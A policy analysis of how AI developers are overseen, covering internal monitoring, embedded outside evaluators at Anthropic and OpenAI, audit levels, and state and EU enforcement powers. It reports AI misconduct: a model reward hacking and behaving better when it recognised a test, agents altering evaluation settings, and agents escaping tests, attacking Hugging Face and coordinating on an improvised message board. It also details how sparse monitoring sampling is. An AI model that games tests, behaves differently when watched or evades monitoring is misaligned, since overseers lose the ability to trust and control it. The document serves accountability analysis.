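### Reporting on systems that nobody fully observes

An AI developer may report wrongly about its models because nobody in the company knows the truth, whereas the accountants at WorldCom's headquarters knew which entries they had changed.

One reason is that a large developer's models do far more than people can review. Anthropic uses other models to monitor its internal use, and covers the most common coding tools best. It examines a sample of only 0.2 percent of some other traffic in which models use tools. If a model misbehaved ten times in that traffic, the sample would have about a 2 percent chance of including any of those instances. A second filter reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases Mowshowitz describes, it also removed most of the real alarms. Staff then read around 50 cases a week.

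A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic trained an early version of its Opus 4.8 model to seek high scores, and it learned to cheat more often. On one set of programming problems that could not be solved honestly, this version cheated significantly less when the instructions described the exercise as a test for cheating. Its written reasoning often explained that restraint was the expected behaviour in the test. The same description made little difference to the model before this training. A developer that used such a test for its safety report could record the result accurately and still be wrong about how the model behaves elsewhere.

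At OpenAI, AI agents changed the settings of an evaluation. A safety report based on an altered test would contain a false result even if every employee had acted honestly. Before a model goes into wide internal use at Anthropic, most of the evidence about its safety comes from earlier versions, because the final one is too new.

Penalties for lying don't prevent this kind of error, and badly designed ones can make it worse. The 15-day reporting deadline in SB 53 starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that searches its records thoroughly will face the deadline more often than one that doesn't search. Requiring developers to keep complete logs and examine them regularly would remove some of the advantage of not searching. Anthropic could find out what had passed through its contractors' platforms over eleven months only because the raw transcripts still existed.

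## What can outside evaluators see and publish at AI companies?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers work inside their offices. The industry calls them embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with access close to an employee's, though several have much less. The companies picked all of them. They can see some of a developer's records and verify some of its claims. None of them can order a company to change anything, so their influence depends on what they may look at and what they may tell the public.

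### How the terms improved

As recently as 2025, a developer could often stop an evaluator from publishing. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, it tested whether a malicious user could retrain the model to be dangerous. The evaluator METR reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. METR (2025) disclosed that a nondisclosure agreement had required it to submit its public summary to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that OpenAI had the final say on what evaluators contributed to its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models.

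Evaluators also often had limited access to models, limited information and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). They pointed out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without saying what this means. Short evaluations are a particular problem when they find nothing, because two days of testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability but provide only very weak evidence that it has none.

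METR negotiated better terms for a pilot study in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. The companies decided which non-public information about them METR could use, but they could not veto the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents used inside the four companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation very hard to stop.

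The companies could, however, leave the study without public notice at any point before approving those facts. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, readers would have seen a report on the other four and thought the industry safer than it was.

METR also disclosed that its dependence on good relations with the companies had affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. In some cases, it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour is a reason to believe them. But the admission shows that a company can influence an evaluator without paying it or editing its report.

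### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. CNA reported that this access was roughly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may otherwise talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

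Talking freely with employees may help outside evaluators more than access to the company's computers. An evaluator with a login still has to know which of many thousands of documents to open, and an employee who remembers an embarrassing incident can point to the right one.

METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may describe those redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

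These are probably the best terms a frontier developer has publicly given an outsider, but they leave important gaps. Without customer data, METR has to rely on Anthropic's account of how customers misuse its models. A narrow category can also contain most of the evidence that matters, as it did in METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing.

Anthropic has a lower standard for evaluators it knows less well. It is developing three tiers:

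- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public.
- The top tier adds employee-like access. METR is the only member.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its models. When Anthropic announced the partnership in September, it had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how Faculty would report its findings.

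Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and the two sides establish a working relationship. A right to comment would be enough to address any mistakes a newcomer may make about a complicated system. Requiring approval is also hard to reconcile with a September statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Giving new evaluators less freedom than established ones also gives the newcomers a reason to soften their criticism. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication after the current review, so SecureBio could miss out on both if Anthropic dislikes the result.

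### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organisations:

- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess, for example, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour.
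- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for desired results.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

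According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can receive unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each assessment needs. That is far more than most evaluators got in 2025. However, Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

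Critics objected most to the limits on conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

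An employee who wants to report a problem quietly therefore can't do so through Apollo. OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the stated reason involved inappropriately sharing information with outsiders. The dismissals may have been justified, but they are unlikely to encourage others to speak. The three researchers say the new rules make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They have a grievance against the company, but they also know how it deals with evaluators.

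Apollo also cannot publish information based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team repeated a failed safety test until the model passed. If Apollo finds the records of the earlier runs, it can report them. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

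This rule has some merit, because employees can be mistaken and a company's formal statement is harder to disown than an informal remark. But the rule is least useful when the company has something to hide. It would be better to let the assessor publish what an employee said, label it as unconfirmed and print the company's answer beside it.

The main restriction on Transluce is that it is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses internally but has not released, though it will examine at least one. This withholds the most informative findings, because the public knows least about these models. Transluce will give its unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose directors have more power to act on it than readers do. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. Whenever it asks for more access,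 it will publish the request and OpenAI's answer, a safeguard that every evaluator could easily copy.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment in early 2027, with broader access.

The choice of questions may matter even more than these conditions, because an excellent study of one training run would not reveal a broken promise about another. METR wanted to survey misalignment broadly and analyse internal incidents, but the agreed scope was narrower, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four projects tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

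Earlier visits to OpenAI were shorter. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had two days on site at first and six in total. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that the three evaluators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Later, one employee from each nonprofit spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. On October 22, METR published the results, including several new vulnerabilities.

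| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit on what it can learn | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged documents or model architecture | METR, subject to narrow redactions that it can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope | Anthropic must approve |
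| METR at four companies, early 2026 | Risks from AI agents used internally | Companies could leave silently | METR, but companies approved the use of non-public facts |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Approved employees only | Apollo, subject to redactions and the attestation rule |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Other runs and incidents are outside the scope | METR controls its findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information |
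| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models and selected tests | Transluce, subject to redactions and with nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Goodfire will publish some findings |

### Trade secrets and security

The companies' strongest reason for these limits is that evaluators see information competitors would pay a great deal for. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes the companies' fear that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. The companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. If such a ban covered whole organisations and not just individuals, METR could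 not work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, as it does now.

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, weeks after publicly endorsing editorial independence. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. One of the two people said Anthropic's position had softened by October 8, a week before the company announced METR's terms.

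Security is also a concern. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors. An evaluator with access to several developers would be an attractive target for spies. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

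Evaluators mostly accept that some material must stay secret. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose any redactions or limits on access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise to describe such limits in its own report. Transluce will record its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, so that readers can compare them with those of other assessments.

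Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to accept a trusted outsider's opinion in place of public evidence, even if the outsider is honest. Financial auditors can keep a client's records confidential because accountants broadly agree on how to measure profit, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Other researchers need to see the evidence so that they can debate what it shows and develop standards.

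This is a good argument for publishing test results and descriptions of incidents, but a weaker one for publishing methods that would help a rival train models faster. The companies' reasons also justify redacting reports much better than restricting whom assessors may question. Apollo's assessors work on site, and OpenAI can redact secrets from their reports before publication, so restricting whom they may question adds little protection for trade secrets. It also makes it much harder for them to discover a problem that managers have not mentioned.

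### Who pays the evaluators?

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR and Transluce come closest to this standard. METR does not charge developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

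Faculty's position is more awkward because Accenture owns it. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use it. Accenture is far too large to depend on this business, but an unfavorable report from Faculty could frighten the customers Accenture hopes to sell its services to. Even if Faculty's engineers are honest, readers would be right to want a second opinion.

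Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and its findings should probably count as help with OpenAI's research rather than as an audit of it. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence.

The difficulty goes beyond money, because an evaluator that loses its access can no longer do its main work, while the developer can invite another evaluator. The evaluator's staff may also hope for a job at the company they are assessing. OpenAI's protocols address that temptation with conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but these don't make the evaluator less dependent on an invitation.

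Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a central pool, as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors, could reduce this dependence. Few organisations are qualified to assess frontier models, so random assignment would be difficult for now. Back-checking would be easier. Two evaluators could test the same claim without seeing each other's results, and a third body could compare their reports.

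### What would it take to rule out deception?

The four levels of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose, which they call AI Assurance Levels, work roughly as follows:

1. At the lowest level, the auditor examines particular systems for a limited time. It has to trust that the company has supplied genuine and reasonably complete information.
2. At the second level, the auditor gets more non-public information and looks at the organisation as well as its models. It can check more statements against internal records, but largely trusts the records themselves.
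3. At the third level, the auditor relies much less on the company's account and tests most important claims against evidence of its own. A careful and well-coordinated deception could still succeed.
4. At the highest level, verification is continuous, and the auditor takes nothing important on trust.

Brundage and colleagues consider only the lowest two levels feasible now, and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR's work at Anthropic is probably closest to the second level, because its staff can interview employees and search internal systems. OpenAI's pilots are nearer to the lowest, because OpenAI and the assessors agree in advance on which systems and records the assessments will cover.

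An auditor with full access to a company's files still can't rule out deception if the company controls the files. Suppose a developer tests one version of a model, records the results accurately and then gives customers a more dangerous version. Every document the auditor reads could be genuine. To detect the switch, the auditor would need its own way to check whether the tested and deployed models are identical. It could compare digital fingerprints of the two, but this would work only if the company could not tamper with the equipment that produced them.

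Hidden models are even harder to rule out. If a developer owns 100,000 chips and its logs cover the use of only 80,000, the other 20,000 might be idle or training a system that appears in no report. An auditor would have to know how many chips the company controls, including rented ones, and measure their use independently. It would have to do both continuously, because a company could hide a project during a two-week visit and resume it afterwards. So only the continuous checks at the highest level could rule out a deception large enough to matter.

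There is little evidence that frontier developers are running schemes of this kind. The known faults in their reports are mostly errors, omissions and favourable wording, which an auditor at the second level has a decent chance of finding. Second-level audits are therefore worth doing without waiting for perfect verification, although they don't prove that a company has hidden nothing.

### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

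Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to detect risks before they harm the public. METR may well do similar daily work, but its authority is very different from the examiners'.

A bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away. Federal law lets examiners of national banks inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and knowingly telling them a material lie is a crime. METR, by contrast, is at Anthropic by invitation, and an employee who misled its staff would normally face consequences only from the employer.

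Bank examiners can also see more than AI evaluators can. Anthropic withholds legally privileged documents from METR, perhaps partly because a company that shows such a document to an outsider may lose the right to keep it from an opponent in court. Congress solved this problem for banks by letting them keep the privilege when they share documents with their regulators. It could do the same for AI developers that share documents with their evaluators.

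Bank examination differs most from METR's work in what happens after someone finds a fault. An examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to correct the fault, stop the bank from growing or remove its managers. METR can recommend a change and publish a report. If Anthropic ignored the recommendation, METR would have to rely on customers, investors or legislators to respond.

METR has more freedom to publish than a bank examiner. Bank examination reports are confidential, and even the bank usually may not disclose them. But regulators can act on a report without publishing it, while METR can put pressure on a company only by publishing, so a redaction weakens METR far more than secrecy weakens a bank regulator.

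The small number of evaluators is another problem. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, welcomed the arrangement as exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both have a point, since six people can find serious faults but can't show that they have found them all.

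Even a large team with legal powers can miss important information. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on trades by a unit in London while the agency that supervises national banks had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that JPMorgan had left the unit's data out of regular reports to the agency, and that the agency had been slow to notice. An AI developer's evaluators therefore need a list of the reports they should be receiving, so they can notice when one is missing.

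### What did the companies promise the White House?

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The accord contains four voluntary commitments, including the use of independent external auditors or evaluators, but it gave no dates. On December 3, the White House published a timetable that the companies had agreed with its AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

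| Date | What each company has said it will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

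This is useful progress, particularly at companies that have published less about their safety work than Anthropic or OpenAI. The dates are soon and easy to check, so outsiders will be able to tell by February which companies have hired an auditor.

It will be much harder to tell whether the auditor can do a serious job. Stan points out that the commitments are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The timetable also doesn't specify what an auditor may see, which standard it should apply, how independent it must be or whether it can publish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31 for a two-week review of one model and keeping the right to approve the report. Another could give 20 evaluators the access METR has at Anthropic, and both would have hired an external auditor.

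Each company will set the minimum standards for its own controls, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company complies with a very weak standard. The last item is weaker still, because a company only has to aim to hold the meeting.

OpenAI has said that its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. That is plausible, because those commitments fall well short of the employee-like access that Altman promised. A company can more easily abandon a specific promise once it has joined others in a vaguer one. The White House could reduce this risk by asking every company to publish its auditor's terms, including the scope, the fee, the limits on interviews and the right to redact. Publishing these terms would reveal no trade secrets, and readers could judge the value of each audit before it began.

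## Who can already compel an AI developer to change course?

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI can recommend changes, but the companies can ignore their recommendations. Some public officials have stronger powers. The attorneys general of California and Delaware come closest to having outside control over a frontier developer's commitments, because OpenAI made agreements with both in October 2025 about how it would make safety decisions.

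### How the states gained leverage over OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later built a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. In 2024, it planned to end that control, which would have made it easier to raise money. But a charity cannot simply give its assets away, and American states enforce this rule. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, and Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of charities incorporated there. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most work, benefits everyone. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) therefore identifies the beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

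After both attorneys general intervened, OpenAI left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in charge of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which can make profits but has a public purpose in its charter. The attorneys general agreed not to object to the change in return for about 20 commitments. They had the most bargaining power just before they agreed, and since then they have had to rely mainly on the terms they obtained.

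### What OpenAI promised California

California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Its main terms on safety are:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, and a contract gives it an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
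- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors get.
- Within a year, at least one more Foundation director must serve only on the Foundation's board.

The power to halt a release is much easier to enforce than the directors' duty to consider only the mission, because anyone can see whether a model is on sale. To enforce the duty, a court would have to work out why directors approved the release, and few directors would record that they had put revenue ahead of safety.

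The state itself has a more limited role. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. OpenAI must give the office timely information about its operations before these meetings. The Foundation must also give the office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission, a weakening of its own right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The state cannot veto these changes, so if it objects, it has those 21 days to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

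The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review these transactions, such as a sale of control of OpenAI. The Foundation does not have to pay for reviews of safety incidents, so if OpenAI's agents escape from a test, the state has to pay for its own computer scientists.

Either side can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, but the agreement sets no penalty for a breach. It has no end date or exit condition, so it lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it. But OpenAI can reduce the safety committee's authority without consent, as long as it tells the attorney general in advance. New York's pledge to bondholders protected its control board much better.

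California can ask questions and sue, but under the agreement only OpenAI's safety committee can withhold approval of a release. The committee's members are directors of the organisation it oversees, so it is not an outside control body.

### The state relied on OpenAI's information

The agreement's main weakness is in its last paragraph, where the attorney general says he is "expressly and solely relying" on information and assurances from OpenAI. Delaware hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis, to analyse the transaction. Their analysis was an independent check on the finances, but it could not show whether OpenAI's test environments were secure.

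California agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material fact. This gives the state grounds to reopen the matter if OpenAI misled it, but somebody has to discover the omission first. Reversing the restructuring would become harder with time, because investors and employees now hold shares in the new company.

Critics think the state already has grounds to revisit the deal. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) asked the attorney general, Rob Bonta, to do so. A member of the coalition said that evidence from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, increasingly suggested that the company had withheld important facts. That allegation is unproven, but the coalition also wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets, which would be useful whether or not OpenAI had hidden anything.

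California also has a financial interest in OpenAI's success. The first commitment in the agreement is to keep both headquarters in the state, and the preamble mentions the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that investment in AI helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, and that about half of the money was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. This interest may make the state hesitate to stop a company from growing, although Bonta still sued OpenAI a year after the agreement.

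### Has the safety committee used its power?

The committee could only make recommendations to the board when OpenAI (2024) created it in May 2024, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member. The present committee has more power and has used it. Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said that nobody at the company had resisted.

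Sworn testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever managers want. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI changed as a result. A delay could mean a three-day wait for a missing document or a six-month halt over a dangerous ability.

In September 2026, lawyers and advocates from two AI policy groups reviewed OpenAI's compliance with the agreements. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, though it had hired people to make grants. The committee's members are all part-time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". His description is hard to reconcile with an agreement that gives the nonprofit's committee final say over safety.

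Staff matter because the committee can halt only what it knows about. OpenAI's employees noticed agents exchanging messages on an improvised board as early as May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, but did not understand what this meant. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they told the committee. Сизов (2026) noted in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents.

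The same review criticised the overlap between the two boards. Kolter was then the only Foundation director not also on the company's board. The two directors who joined in July run companies that are OpenAI customers. A director on both boards is supposed to ignore shareholders' interests in safety decisions but consider them in financial ones, and a decision to delay a profitable model is both. OpenAI has not publicly said what it counts as a "safety and security" issue, so outsiders can't tell how often the stricter duty applies.

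OpenAI has since dealt with part of this complaint. On September 9, it appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who once led alignment research at the company, to the Foundation's board and the safety committee. The OpenAI Foundation says he attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, accepts that his appointment met the requirement for a second independent director about six weeks before the deadline, but notes that the other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

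Christiano gives the committee expertise it needed. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also said that people should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and it is sensible to judge his committee the same way. But one part-time expert can't replace a staff of investigators. Christiano also still advises the federal centre that tests AI models, though he now has to stay out of all model evaluations there. Transluce's unredacted report will at least give the committee one account of OpenAI's safety tests that managers did not write.

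A share listing would test these arrangements, and OpenAI may go public in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm before any listing that the committee's contractual rights will survive it. California should want the same, because public shareholders will have much more reason to complain about a delayed model than the charity's beneficiaries have to complain about one released too soon.

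### Which laws apply to every developer?

The agreements bind only OpenAI. Other powers cover the whole industry, but officials have barely begun to use them on frontier developers. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Legal basis | Who can use it | Strongest sanctions | Known use against frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | No fine announced |
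| New York's RAISE Act | The state's attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | None, because it takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Withdrawal of a model from the European market; fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue | No fine or withdrawal announced |
| Consumer protection law | State attorneys general and the FTC | Court orders to change business practices, and financial penalties | Suits against OpenAI; FTC demands for documents from OpenAI and Anthropic |
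| Securities law | The SEC, prosecutors and investors | A halt to a share sale, damages, bans on executives, or prison for fraud | Requests for scrutiny before OpenAI's listing |

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Only the attorney general can seek a fine under it, and only if a large developer fails to publish a required document or to report an incident, breaks its own safety framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Employees can sue over retaliation for certain disclosures about danger. The law does not give the state power to approve models or stop their release.

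SB 53 also defines a reportable incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that the law did not require it to report the attack.

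A developer can also limit its exposure by choosing what to put in its framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules, separate from its long-standing Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a weaker version of the old one. It says the Preparedness Framework covers models used inside the company and requires OpenAI to stop further development of a model that reaches a critical level of capability. The new framework, it says, mostly covers models that OpenAI releases and doesn't include the commitment to stop development. If that is right, SB 53 punishes OpenAI for breaking the promises in the new framework but not the stronger ones in the Preparedness Framework.

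After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in favour of adding mandatory shutdown controls and independent audits to SB 53, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The company could commission thorough audits now, without waiting for the legislature.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, will receive the reports and can write detailed rules. The office could matter more than the act's higher fines, because the department has long experience of examining reluctant companies.

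The version of the bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban. Under the new law, New York will be able to punish developers that make false statements or fail to make required disclosures, but it won't be able to block a release merely because the model is too dangerous.

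### Europe's power to restrict a model

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers of any of these laws. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models through the AI Office, a department with its own technical staff. The office can proceed in steps:

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are insufficient, or it suspects that a model poses a risk on the scale of the whole EU, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer may have to give them access to the source code.
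3. It can require the developer to comply with the law or reduce a serious risk.
4. It can require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing any of these demands or supplying misleading information. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its annual revenue would be $40 billion and the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, which is 1,200 times the largest fine for one violation of SB 53.

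The power to test a model is as useful as the power to fine, because the office can choose its own evidence instead of relying on the developer's report. The developer cannot pick the evaluator or insist on approving the findings, the way Anthropic can with SecureBio's review.

These powers have two gaps. First, the AI Act mainly covers models that a developer puts on the European market, so a model that a company is still testing or uses only for its own research may fall outside it. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Second, withdrawing a model from Europe doesn't stop its developer from training a more powerful one in Texas.

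The other gap is political, because a withdrawal would take a popular product away from European customers and probably anger the American government. The Commission will therefore want to be very sure of its case. It has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to say whether it will use the strongest ones.

### What share listings change

Developers that sell shares to the public are subject to securities law. Jin reported that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares the following week. Before a sale, the SEC can issue a stop order if the company's filing contains a material falsehood or omits something investors need to know. After a listing, the company must publish regular reports that its chief executive and finance director certify. The SEC can sue over false statements in these reports and ask a court to ban those responsible from running listed companies.

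The SEC can also ask a court for a monitor, as it did at WorldCom, where it obtained intrusive control. If an AI developer were publicly listed and deceived its investors, the SEC could ask for similar control over it.

The main limit of securities law is that it punishes a company for hiding a risk from investors but not for taking it. A company can warn in a filing that its models might escape human control and cause enormous damage, and then go on building them. A danger that falls mainly on outsiders may also affect the share price too little to count as material.

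The prospect of a stock market listing may still make companies more careful. Anthropic acknowledged in its SEC filing that it had met its early-warning threshold. Lawyers tend to read such filings closely, although there is no proof that this changed Anthropic's wording.

Officials have also started to look at OpenAI's planned listing. *OpenAI Report Card* says ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to scrutinise Altman's personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI. Their request concerns conflicts of interest, but a regulator investigating those may also find evidence about safety.

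### California's suit against OpenAI

California has relied on older, broader laws. In August 2026, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to Altman that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", according to City & State PA (2026). Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 30 and sued the company and its Foundation on November 16.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the state's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. It accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during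 tests. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that this is the company's own count of incidents, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

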